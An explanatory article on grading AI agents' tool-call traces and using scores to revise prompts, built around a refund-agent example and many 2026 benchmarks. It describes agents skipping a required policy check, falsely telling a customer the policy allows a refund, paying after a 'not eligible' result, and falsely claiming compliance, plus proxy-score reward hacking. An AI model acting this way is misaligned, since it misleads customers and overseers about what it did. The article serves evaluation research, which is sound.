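# Scoring the tool-call sequences of AI agents and using the scores to revise prompts

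## What is a tool-call trace, and how do its scores come to change a prompt?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on other systems, for example by searching a database, sending an email, or paying out money. Each action is a tool call. Many requests need several calls in a row, and the software can keep a record of the whole run, called a trace. To make an agent more dependable, developers run it on test queries, score the traces, and revise the agent's instructions based on the scores.

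NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and some discretion in using them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, emphasizes that discretion in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which describes an agent as directing its own work instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. An ordinary refund program calls the same functions in the same order every time, but an agent's model chooses the order anew on each run and may get it wrong, so its call sequences need to be scored.

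### Model, tools, prompt and harness

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a database by itself. The developer therefore gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description of its purpose and the arguments that it takes. A tool call is an output in which the model asks for one of these tools and fills in the arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers that happens to list issuing refunds among its example tools, sets out the exchange in five stages:

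1. The application sends the model a prompt and the tools on offer.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the corresponding code.
4. The application sends the tool's output back to the model.
5. The model replies with a final answer, or with more calls.

The model never runs code itself. To issue a refund, it outputs a request, and other software makes the payment. The model can therefore write "I have refunded your order" when no payment function ran, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone that it is false.

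The system prompt is the standing text that the developer places before the user's message. It describes the agent's job, and OpenAI recommends that it also state when to use each tool and when not to. The harness is the software around the model that passes it prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the outputs. Sources differ on whether the harness includes the prompt. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness from the prompt and tool descriptions, which it calls scaffolding, but notes that some products use "harness" for everything except the model. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) counts the instructions as part of the harness. The narrower sense, which excludes the prompt, is more useful when a developer rewrites the prompt and leaves the software unchanged to learn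 what effect the new wording has.

A trace is the full record of one run: messages, tool calls with their arguments, tool outputs and the final answer. OpenAI's *Trace grading* also includes the model's reasoning steps. Other writers call much the same thing a transcript, trajectory or rollout. The tool-call sequence is the ordered list of calls within the trace.

An agent's final message may not match the state of the world after the trace ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. A test that checks the airline's database to see whether the reservation exists is called a state check.

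### A refund agent that skips a step

Take an online shop whose agent handles refund requests. The agent has four tools, and the shop wants it to call them in a fixed order:

- `verify_identity` confirms that the customer owns the account.
- `get_order` fetches the order.
- `check_policy` takes the order and the customer's reason, and returns whether the shop's rules allow a refund.
- `issue_refund` pays the money.

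This list is the reference sequence, the calls that the test's author expects for the query. The rules are available through `check_policy` and are not in the prompt, which reads: "You handle refund requests. Verify the customer, look up the order and make sure the refund is within policy before you pay it."

A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the money back. The trace contains three calls.

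| Call | Arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity` | customer C-208 | verified |
| `get_order` | order 4417 | kettle, $48.00, delivered 9 days ago |
| `issue_refund` | order 4417, $48.00 | processed |

The agent then gives its final answer: "Our policy allows a refund on this order, so I have returned $48.00 to your card."

The amount in that answer matches the output of `get_order`, and the output of `issue_refund` supports the claim of payment. But no output supports the claim about the policy, because `check_policy` never ran. The run therefore contains both a skipped step (a required call that the agent never executed) and a fabricated result (a value or completed action that the agent reports without support from any tool output).

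The two faults can occur separately. An agent could skip the check and say nothing about the policy, or it could run the check, receive "not eligible", and tell the customer the opposite. When both faults occur in the same run, a scheme that allows one label per run can record only one of them. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gives each response exactly one label. It defines Tool-Skip as the absence of a valid executed call, and Output-Fabrication as calling the tool but adding invented structured information that the tool did not return. With `check_policy` as the expected tool, the kettle run would be labelled Tool-Skip, and the invented policy finding would not be counted.

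The refund may be correct. Suppose the shop refunds damaged goods for 30 days after delivery and the kettle qualifies. The database then ends in the right condition, and the run passes a state check. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for a run that counts as successful although the agent broke a required procedure or misreported what it did. They divide an agent's actions into reading information, writing changes to the environment, and communicating with the user. In the kettle run, the agent made the right write but skipped a required read and told the customer something it had no basis for. They also audit what the agent did separately from what it said about the policy, which suits this trace because it has faults in both. The customer with the kettle suffers no harm, but an agent that behaved the same way would also refund a customer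 whose order arrived 40 days ago, and would give that customer the same false assurance.

### The cycle from score to prompt

Improving a prompt is a cycle of five steps: running the test queries, scoring the traces, diagnosing the failures, editing the prompt, and rerunning the queries to decide whether to keep the edit.

A test query for the refund agent consists of a customer's message, a starting database and a condition for success. Because model outputs vary, Anthropic recommends running each query several times, each time from a clean environment. Without the reset, order 4417 would already be refunded when the second attempt at the kettle query began. Anthropic also advises developers to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, which for the shop means including customers who don't qualify for a refund under the policy. If every customer in the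 test qualified, an agent that never consulted the policy would lose no points on a state check.

A grader, which can be code, a language model or a person, then assigns the trace a score. The kettle run passes a state check but fails when code compares its calls with the reference sequence. Such a comparison can use one of several matching rules. LangChain, which publishes an open-source package for these comparisons, cites looking up a policy before authorising an action as a case for requiring strict order. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, should also fail the run if it is asked whether the tool outputs support the final answer.

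The developer still has to turn one pass and two fails into a score. The run scores 0 if every grader must pass, one third if the developer averages the results, and 1 if the developer counts only the state check.

Anthropic gives a sample test for a refund agent with three required calls, which verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100, and send a confirmation. The policy lookup is not on that list and appears only in an instruction to the LLM judge to check whether the reply is based on the lookup's results. The sample is only an illustration, but a test built this way would not catch a skipped lookup if the judge missed it.

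Diagnosing a low score requires reading the traces. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) suggests starting with about 50 failing traces, writing a short description of each error, and then grouping the descriptions into categories. The guide places this first round of reading before any automatic scoring, so that the graders measure faults somebody has seen. For the refund agent, many traces without `check_policy` could have several explanations. The prompt includes an instruction to "make sure" the refund is within policy but never names the tool, so the model may rely on a guess instead of looking up the policy. The tool's description may be vague. Or the grader may be at fault. If `get_order` had started returning the refund rules along with the order, the agent could give a well-founded answer without a separate lookup. Anthropic recommends reading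 transcripts regularly because a low score alone doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

A person or a prompt optimiser can then edit the prompt to address the diagnosed cause. A prompt optimiser is a program, usually built on a language model, that proposes prompt edits and keeps those that score better. If the vague wording was the cause, the shop might add: "Call `check_policy` after `get_order` and before any refund. Do not say what the policy allows unless `check_policy` has returned a result." The first sentence addresses the skipped step, and the second addresses the fabricated result.

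Changing a tool is sometimes a better repair than editing the prompt. OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that the agent always calls in sequence. The shop could build the policy check into `issue_refund` and have the code reject refunds for ineligible orders. That would guarantee that the check runs before any payment, whereas a new sentence in the prompt only makes it more likely.

Then the developer runs the queries again, because the edit may have fixed the kettle case but broken another. For instance, the agent may now check the policy when customers only want to know where their parcel is. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a post on Google's developer blog, suggest that developers could automate this process by having a model rewrite its own system prompt until a failing test passes, using the remaining tests to catch new faults. They also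 warn that single runs are noisy and prefer to measure pass rates across batches of runs. Developers can choose how much to automate. According to OpenAI, a common starting point is for the system to propose changes and a developer to approve them, with more automation as trust in the tests grows.

### Training examples, selection set and held-out set

Repeating this cycle can fit the prompt to the test queries. An editor who has read the kettle trace can write a prompt that handles kettles, and a rerun on the same query is then weak evidence of how the prompt handles other requests. Developers therefore divide their test queries into three groups.

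| Group | Use in the cycle | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The editor reads their traces and scores | Ideas for edits |
| Selection set | Its scores decide which prompt to keep | A choice among candidate prompts |
| Held-out set | No part in writing or choosing the prompt | An estimate of how good the chosen prompt is |

The training examples, which *AdaGEPA* (2026) calls the feedback set, go to whoever edits the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes an optimiser in which the editing model receives the current system prompt and, for each run in a small batch, the user's input, the response and the score.

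The editor should see only the scores from the selection set, which many papers call the validation set. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), for example, the model that revises the prompt never sees the set's inputs or outputs. A candidate prompt that scores well on this set has at least handled queries it wasn't written for.

That still doesn't measure the winner fairly, because if a developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the best scorer, part of its lead may be luck on those particular queries. The held-out set is meant to remove that luck. OpenAI advises running such a set only once, after all tuning. Its advice is about tuning an LLM judge, but it also applies to an agent's prompt, since a developer who keeps checking the held-out scores may start using them to choose prompts. The held-out queries should also differ in substance from the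 ones used for tuning. In the shop example, a second cracked kettle with another order number would be too similar. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) uses held-out tasks that share no topic with anything the optimiser saw.

The guidance for DSPy, a framework for building and optimising language-model programs, suggests using at least 300 examples for training and selection together, with 20% for training and 80% for selection, plus a separate held-out set. People who train neural networks often reverse these proportions. A plausible reason for the small training share is that an editor can get the idea for a new instruction from a few bad traces, while choosing reliably between two similar prompts takes many queries. A shop with 400 past requests could use 60 for training, 240 for selection and 100 for the held-out set.

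Biddulph and Carroll use "held-out" for both the validation set they use to choose prompts and their final test set. A reader who sees a gain on "held-out" queries should check whether those queries helped to choose the prompt.

### Correct scores and better agents

The cycle can fail in two independent ways. First, the score may describe the trace incorrectly. An LLM judge may wrongly accept the confident sentence about the shop's policy as well supported, or a strict comparison may fail a careful agent for calling `get_order` again after a timeout. In either case, the editor then tries to fix the wrong thing.

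The other question is whether a higher score means a better agent. Suppose the new prompt works and the agent now calls `check_policy` on every request. For one customer the tool returns "not eligible", and the agent pays the refund anyway. A grader that only compares the order of calls gives full marks because the four calls are in the right order, so the score rises even though the shop has lost money. The developer is optimising a proxy score, a stand-in for the quality that the shop cares about. Biddulph and Carroll make the same distinction between the proxy reward that an optimiser maximises and the true reward that people want. Holding queries back does not help, because the same grader scores the held-out set and would give this agent full marks there too.

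## How is a sequence of tool calls scored against an expected one?

An agent can depart from the reference sequence by leaving out calls, adding or repeating calls, changing their order, or filling in the wrong arguments. Scoring rules differ mainly in which of these departures they penalize.

A second run of the refund agent shows how far apart the rules can be. The reference sequence is still `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`. This time the agent looks up the order before it verifies the customer, never checks the policy, and pays:

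`get_order` → `verify_identity` → `issue_refund`

The run has two calls in the wrong order and one call missing. Assume for now that all the arguments are correct.

### Pass-or-fail rules

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation for a commercial evaluation service, defines three rules that return either 1 or 0. Exact match requires the same calls as the reference, in the same order, and no others. In-order match requires every reference call in the reference order but allows extra calls in between. Any-order match requires every reference call but allows any order and extra calls. The refund run scores 0 on all three because it is missing a reference call.

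Google Cloud also offers a single-tool check, which returns 1 if a named tool appears anywhere in the trace. It ignores order, repetition and everything else the agent did. For this run, a single-tool check for `check_policy` returns 0, which identifies the more serious fault: the agent never called that tool. Exact match also returns 0, but it would do so for any difference from the expected sequence.

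LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes four pass-or-fail modes. Strict mode corresponds to exact match, and unordered mode accepts the same calls in any order but no extras. Superset mode passes if the agent's calls include all the reference calls, so it is the same test as any-order match. Subset mode passes if the agent made no call outside the reference. The refund run passes in subset mode because all three of its calls are on the list, but so would a run that called only `issue_refund`. LangChain recommends subset mode to check that an agent stays within its expected scope, but this mode cannot detect a skipped step, so a shop that wants to require its policy check needs superset mode.

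### Graded scores

Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. Extra calls lower precision and missing calls lower recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, the documentation for an open-source Python library, describes two versions of F1 that differ in how they count matching calls. Let *m* be the number of matching calls, *a* the number of calls the agent made, and *r* the number in the reference. Precision is *m/a*, recall is *m/r*, and F1 simplifies to 2*m*/(*a* + *r*).

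- In the in-order version, *m* is the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of calls that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- In the any-order version, *m* is the size of the multiset overlap. For each tool, the grader compares how often the agent called it with how often the reference lists it, takes the smaller number, and adds these numbers up.

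For the refund run, *a* is 3 and *r* is 4. The longest common subsequence has two calls, because it can include only one of the swapped pair before `issue_refund`. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and in-order F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. If order doesn't matter, all three calls match, so precision is 1, recall is 3/4, and any-order F1 is 6/7, or 0.86.

Researchers use other formulas too. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, divide the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the longer sequence, which gives 2/4. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for geographic analysis, bases its exact match on strict prefix matching, which compares calls from the start. The refund run differs from the reference at its first call, so it has no matching prefix.

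| Rule | Score for the refund run |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| In-order match, pass or fail | 0 |
| Longest common subsequence divided by the longer sequence | 0.50 |
| In-order F1 | 0.57 |
| Any-order match, pass or fail | 0 |
| Any-order F1 | 0.86 |
| Subset mode | pass |

An "in-order" score for this one run can be 0, 0.50 or 0.57, so a published figure means little without its formula.

Any-order F1, the most lenient of the graded scores, drops only slightly when the agent pays without checking the policy, because it gives the policy check the same weight as a routine lookup. An agent that makes all four calls but looks up the order three times instead of once gets 0.80, which is lower than the score for skipping the check. In-order F1 has a similar problem. An agent that makes all four calls but swaps the first two gets 0.75, while the kettle run, which made its calls in the right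 order but left out the policy check, gets 0.86. The penalty for omitting a call also shrinks as the reference gets longer. With a reference of ten calls, omitting one lowers F1 by about 0.05.

Partial credit can also hide errors across a whole test set. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 questions that each need several independent calls. The model's average F1 was 0.905, but it got every call and argument right on only 80% of the questions. *T1-Bench* (2026) reports both kinds of score. It uses precision, recall and F1 for tool choice and parameters, and a conversation passes only if the agent made every reference call with every reference parameter and reproduced every tool output. The pass rule doesn't limit extra calls, so an agent could improve its chances of passing by calling every tool it has. For the shop, it would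 be sensible to make `check_policy` a hard requirement and give the rest a graded score.

### Matching the arguments

Pydantic's sequence comparison compares only tool names, so an agent that calls the four tools in the right order but refunds order 4471 instead of 4417 gets a full score. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if their arguments are also the same.

Exact string matching can be too strict for arguments. *PluginEval* (2026), a function-calling benchmark, rejects it because differently worded arguments can mean the same thing. For example, the refund agent could give `check_policy` the reason "cracked lid" or "lid arrived cracked". Fixed rules can remove some of this variation. *UniToolCall* (2026) converts strings to lower case, strips punctuation and articles, ignores spaces, and treats the string "40.7128" as the number 40.7128. Such rules can also remove real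 differences. *UniToolCall* strips digits from tool names, so it would treat `refund_v1` and `refund_v2` as the same tool. To avoid bias, *UniToolCall* leaves out tools with date or time fields.

Other developers use an LLM judge to compare dates and names. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which tests voice agents, instructs its judge to accept "August 20" for 2026-08-20, "Vegas" for "Las Vegas", and numbers within 5% of the expected value. That tolerance may suit a spoken travel search, but it would also accept a $50.40 refund when the expected amount is $48.00. *PluginEval* gives its judge stricter rules. The judge compares each call with a human-verified reference, uses the query only to decide whether two values mean the same thing, and may not accept a call just because it looks plausible. This works only if the reference is correct, and *Switchcraft* (2026) found stored dates with a year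 that nothing in the conversation supported.

Some arguments shouldn't count. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training agents, gives `limit` as an example of a parameter that can vary between equally valid runs. Pydantic has a separate argument check with a subset mode, which requires the expected values and ignores any other arguments. Its sample test for a refund agent checks that `issue_refund` received the right order number. Because the test lists only that number, it would also pass a refund of $480. By default, the argument check covers only the first call to the tool, so an agent could refund the right order and then a wrong one and still pass.

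A grader also needs a rule for failed calls. Pydantic leaves them out of the sequence by default, so an agent whose first `get_order` fails and whose second succeeds isn't penalized for the retry. An agent that pays after `check_policy` returns an error does lose points, because the failed check doesn't count. If the developer includes failed calls, that same run gets a perfect score. The drawback of leaving them out is that the grader misses an attempt to refund $480 that the payment system rejected.

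*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) varied 20 normalisation and rubric choices one at a time. Pooled accuracy was 46.8%, and no change moved it by more than 2.7 points or altered the ranking of the models. This suggests that small adjustments within one grader matter little, but the result doesn't cover changing several at once or larger choices, such as whether to compare arguments at all.

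Once arguments count, the grader must also pair the agent's calls with reference calls. Suppose the reference lists two `get_order` calls for order 4417, the first with no other condition and the second with photos included. The agent makes both calls, the one with photos first. A greedy grader pairs each call with the first unused reference entry it fits. It therefore pairs the call with photos with the unconditional entry and leaves the plain call unmatched, so a correct run scores lower than it should. Arora and colleagues found greedy pairing in three of the eight tools whose scoring code they reviewed, including LangChain's package. *AuditKIT* instead searches for the pairing that matches the most calls.

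They also found that the reviewed tools flatten a run into one list, which loses the difference between calls made together and calls made one after another. A model can request several calls in one response, before it has seen any of their outputs. If it requests `check_policy` and `issue_refund` together, it has committed to the refund whatever the policy check returns, yet the flattened list matches the reference exactly. *AuditKIT* stores the reference as a list of turns, and its parallel precision score falls when the agent groups calls that the reference puts in separate turns.

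### What TRAJECT-Bench measured

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these measures to ten models. It has 1,228 working tools from a public marketplace, in ten domains such as travel, finance and music. The paper reports 5,670 queries, although its breakdown by domain adds up to 5,870.

In the parallel tasks, the calls don't depend on one another, as with a flight search and a hotel search, and the reference is an unordered set. Each parallel task has a simple query that states what the user needs and a hard query that only implies it, for example by asking for hotels with a "good record" instead of a list sorted by review score. In the sequential tasks, later calls need the outputs of earlier ones. In one of these, the agent must get a list of countries, find a country's radio channels, search for artists in a genre those channels play, and fetch an artist's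 profile.

*TRAJECT-Bench* scores a sequence of tool calls in five ways. Exact match compares the tool names with the expected ones but ignores the arguments, which Usage checks. Inclusion is the fraction of the expected tools that the agent called. An LLM judge gives the other two scores by rating how well the calls could solve the query and comparing the final answer with the expected one.

| Model and task | Exact match | Inclusion | Correct final answer |
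|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro, simple parallel | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.911 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, hard parallel | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.498 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, sequential | 0.807 | 0.821 | 0.848 |
| GPT5-mini, simple parallel | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.834 |
| GPT5-mini, hard parallel | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.380 |
| GPT5-mini, sequential | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.677 |

Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are dated, but the gaps between the measures are still useful. Indirect wording cut Gemini-2.5-pro's exact match almost in half. GPT5-mini found 59% of the required tools on hard queries but the exact set on only 15.5% of them, so recall alone overstates performance. Scores also fell as tasks needed more tools, most steeply between three and five. When a search over the tool descriptions chose which tools to offer Claude-4, the model's exact match on hard queries dropped from 44.5% to about 3%, because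 the search found fewer than 60% of the required tools.

He et al. also read failed runs. Models confused similar tools, chose tools without considering their parameters, called tools the task didn't need, and misread indirect requests. Knowing which error occurred helps a developer, because a clearer tool description might fix confusion between similar tools but would do little for misread indirect requests.

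On hard queries, GPT5-mini gave the right answer 38% of the time but made the expected calls only 15.5% of the time, so in at least 22 of every 100 it reached the right answer through calls that didn't match. In some of these runs it may have followed another valid route, and in others it may have answered from memory, which He and colleagues note can happen even after it has called the wrong tools. Exact match scores both cases the same. The benchmark makes alternative routes less likely by removing tools that duplicate one another, but a developer working with a company's existing systems can't always do that.

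### When several sequences are correct

The main objection to scoring against a single reference is that many requests have more than one good solution. In the refund example, `get_order` doesn't use any output from `verify_identity`, so calling it first may be harmless, unless the shop forbids the agent to open an order before verifying the customer's identity. Whether the run made one mistake or two therefore depends on the shop's rules. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), most evaluators of this kind still rely on a single reference path and so penalise legitimate alternatives.

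One response is to write a more flexible reference. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on live tool servers, replaces the fixed list with checkpoints. A checkpoint can name a set of interchangeable tools, and a partial order sets only which steps must come before others. Of its 4,651 checkpoints that require a tool to have some effect, 15.5% can be met with any of two or more tools. The shop could require the order lookup before the policy check, and both the identity and policy checks before payment. Three different sequences of the four calls meet those conditions. The refund run would lose nothing for the swap but would fail for the missing check, a result that neither version of F1 gave.

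*AgentLens* (2026), built for software-engineering agents, takes its reference from actual runs. It merges two or more passing traces into a graph in which every path from start to finish is a known good solution. The quality of the graph depends on the test for "passing". If the shop accepted every run that passed a state check, the kettle run would enter the graph as a good path even though it contains no policy check.

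Arora and colleagues let the test's author list several complete tool-call sequences, and the grader compares the run with the one that fits it best. They call this score optimistic because the grader picks the sequence after seeing the run. *EnvFactory* combines a comparison against a single reference sequence with a state check and a penalty for overlong sequences.

### TRACE: scoring without a reference

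Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, argue that writing down every valid sequence would cost too much, and they do without a reference. Their method, TRACE, is for agents that write a short thought before each call. After each call it adds the tool, the input and the output to a record called the evidence bank. An LLM judge then uses the bank to assess three things:

- Efficiency: once the agent has reached a correct answer, the judge picks out the smallest set of entries from which the answer follows. The score is the size of that set divided by the number of entries in the bank.
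- Hallucination: at each step, the judge decides whether the agent's thought follows from the entries collected so far. The score is the share of steps where it doesn't. Facts that the model recalls from training count as hallucinations too, even if they are true.
- Adaptivity: when a tool fails, the judge checks whether the agent's next step acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative.

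Suppose the agent's thought before paying in the kettle run was that the policy allows the refund. Nothing in the bank supports this, so TRACE should flag it, even though nobody told the judge that `check_policy` was a required call.

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on traces with known faults. They took the reference sequences from two benchmarks, GTA and m&m's, and used a language model to find other valid orders for the same calls. They then inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and calls to unavailable tools, and labelled each one. The GTA set has 761 traces. The m&m's set has 735 and covers only efficiency, because its traces contain no thoughts. For comparison, they also had the same judge models read whole traces without an evidence bank.

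On the GTA traces, the evidence bank raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps from 81.5% to 94.2%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's from 55.7% to 70.5%. It made less difference to GPT-4.1's accuracy on hallucination, which rose by one point to 95.4%, and on adaptivity, which fell by about one point.

Another experiment addressed the problem of several valid paths. It used only correct and efficient traces that differed in the order of their calls, so an ideal evaluator would give each an efficiency score of 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE averaged 98.7 (standard deviation 1.3). PIPA, an earlier method that scores how consistent each state is with the previous one, averaged 77.3 (standard deviation 10.0). This is good evidence that TRACE doesn't penalize harmless changes of order. However, the traces for each query all used the same tools, so the experiment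 doesn't show how well TRACE scores valid paths that use different tools.

TRACE also found differences between agents that their final answers did not show. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both had an overall accuracy of about 0.53 on GTA, but GPT-4.1 adapted to a failed tool in 81% of cases and o3-mini in 63%, averaged over four judges.

Those averages can conceal disagreement between judges. For an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, the efficiency score ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 depending on which model judged it. The validation also relied on faults the researchers inserted, which may be easier for a judge to spot than the ones agents make by themselves. A good score on one measure also doesn't mean that an agent is useful. Mistral-7B solved almost none of the tasks but had a nearly perfect score on hallucination, because it stopped whenever it decided that it couldn't continue.

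Kim and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE doesn't look for the shortest possible route and only counts unnecessary steps among those the agent took. For the shop, a worse problem is that efficiency has no penalty for missing calls. The output of `verify_identity` contributes nothing to the statement that the agent has returned $48.00, so a judge applying the definition literally would class the identity check as unnecessary. An agent that skipped the check would then score higher than one that ran it. Kim and colleagues developed the measure on questions with an answer to work out, where a step that doesn't contribute to the answer is usually wasted. The shop requires some steps whether or not they contribute to the answer, so somebody still has to list the required steps.

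## How are skipped steps detected when the final result is right?

A state check examines only the final database, so nobody has to list the valid sequences of calls. However, reading data doesn't change the database. In the refund example, `verify_identity`, `get_order` and `check_policy` only return information. The final record shows order 4417 refunded for $48.00 whether a run makes all three calls before paying or none of them. To find a skipped check, a grader has to inspect the trace, or the test's author has to pick a case in which skipping the check changes the outcome.

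### What τ-bench checks

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a state check that many later studies have used. The agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy and a set of tools, and it talks to a customer played by a language model. The customer's instructions settle details such as the payment method, so the policy allows only one final database for each task. The score is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required facts, and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent passes if its only database write is the correct return and its messages include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64, regardless of how much it reads.

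Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. For example, the agent might issue the return without getting the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires.

The state check does catch a skipped read when the read would have ruled out a write, because the agent then makes that write. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on a later version of the benchmark, and two people labelled 120 of them. The agent made a forbidden write in 11 of the 120, and the state check failed all 11. Its results matched the human labels for policy compliance about 65% of the time, while labelling every conversation "compliant" would have matched them 69% of the time. This comparison is only weak evidence about skipped reads, since the annotators judged compliance by the final state and often disagreed with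 each other.

Counting missing reads is more direct. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied runs that skip a required check but still end in the right state. According to Im, they found such violations in 8 to 17% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which proposes a way to steer agents through a whole procedure, reports higher rates for an ordinary agent. In runs that passed, 25.4% of the airline writes and 47.6% of the retail writes lacked at least one required earlier read. The figures probably differ in part because the studies used different agents and different lists of required reads.

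*Soteria* (2026), which presents a system that blocks unsafe calls, describes one of the airline tasks in which an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini received full credit even though it cancelled a reservation without checking whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. The paper also faults the agent for upgrading a ticket to business class to make it cancellable. That criticism is weaker because the final database matched the expected one, which suggests that the expected state included the upgrade and that the task's author considered it legitimate.

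*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2024 benchmark with a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. It also introduced five success criteria that can be selected for each task. Action matching, one of the five, requires every listed call to appear in the trace, so it could catch a missing `check_policy` if the task listed that call. It doesn't test the order of the calls, though, and the telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice calls and a banking domain with 698 documents, and corrected faulty tasks in the older domains. Success in the banking domain still depends on the database updates.

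### Turning a required step into a rule

A rule describes something that must be true of every acceptable trace. Code can test it without knowing the rest of the sequence. The shop could write its policy check as a rule in several ways:

- **Occurrence:** the trace contains a `check_policy` call.
- **Precedence:** every `issue_refund` call has a `check_policy` call somewhere before it.
- **Precedence with a result:** every `issue_refund` call has an earlier `check_policy` call for the same order that returned "eligible".

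These rules give different results on four traces.

| Trace | Occurrence | Precedence | Precedence with a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle run, no policy check | fail | fail | fail |
| Agent pays, then checks the policy | pass | fail | fail |
| Check returns "not eligible", agent pays anyway | pass | pass | fail |
| Customer asks where a parcel is, agent only looks up the order | fail | pass | pass |

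The occurrence rule wrongly fails the parcel enquiry, which needed no policy check. The precedence rules pass it because the trace contains no refund for them to apply to. Only the strictest rule catches an agent that runs the check and ignores the result.

A step may also be required only under some conditions. Suppose the shop requires the policy check only for orders above $20. The grader then has to read the price from the output of `get_order`. The kettle cost $48.00, so the rule applies. If the agent never looked up the order, the trace contains no price. The rule should treat a missing price as above the limit, because otherwise the grader would pass an agent that skipped both the lookup and the policy check.

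*LEANGUARD* (2026) is a system that checks agents' calls against formal rules. It expresses ordering requirements with temporal operators, which are logical terms for relations such as "earlier than". It found 411 calls that violated these requirements, mostly because the agent acted before authenticating the customer or reading the relevant record.

*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for following long instruction documents, found failed runs in which the agent retrieved every fact it needed and then ignored the result of its own check. In others, the agent skipped the check and continued as if it had passed. Nearly all the failed runs ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, so a grader can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

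Some researchers try to automate writing the rules. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and tests traces against them. The extracted rules can only be as precise as the prompt. The refund agent's original prompt says to "make sure the refund is within policy" but doesn't name a tool, so AgentPex would have to infer that `check_policy` is the required call.

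The rules can also be wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules that can block tool calls. In one test, its automatic checks accepted only 12 of 115 candidate rules. It also replays rules on recorded runs. In airline runs that had passed, a rule requiring the customer's confirmation before a booking would have blocked five of the six booking calls. Either the agents had broken the policy in those five calls or the rule was too strict. The passing scores don't show which, because a run can pass even if some of its calls broke the policy.

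In other cases the answer depends on what the process owner wants. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, describes a request for a product description in which the agent may only fetch the product directly. An agent that searches the catalogue first breaks this rule, even if it then fetches the right product. Some owners would accept the extra search, so the tool lets each owner decide whether to allow it.

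### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Rules about tool calls don't cover what the agent tells the customer. Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, separates reads, writes and messages so that it can check writes against the policy, and messages against both the policy and the tool outputs. It has four tests of what they call procedural integrity. A run scores 1 on a test if it contains no violations, and 0 otherwise.

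| Test | Question | Kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Did the agent's actions follow the policy? | 0 |
| Policy faithfulness | Did its statements about the policy match the policy? | depends on the reading |
| Execution consistency | Did the actions it claimed match the calls it made? | 1 |
| Data faithfulness | Did the data it reported match the tool outputs? | 1 |

Policy faithfulness is difficult to judge here. In τ-bench the agent's prompt contains the whole policy, so any statement that matches the policy is also supported by what the agent has read. The refund agent sees the rules only by calling `check_policy`. If it skips that call and says "our policy allows a refund", a judge given the shop's rules would mark the statement true, while a judge that checks what the agent had seen would mark it unsupported. Tracing claims to tool outputs is a separate problem from compliance,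 and the kettle run fails the compliance test whichever judge is used.

Cao et al. then apply a gate. They multiply the benchmark's own success score by the four integrity scores and by two more, which measure whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. A single 0 makes the product 0. If the agent in the kettle run respected the customer's wishes and answered every question, the average of the six integrity and customer scores would be at least 0.67. The gate gives the run 0, and Cao et al. class it as a corrupt success.

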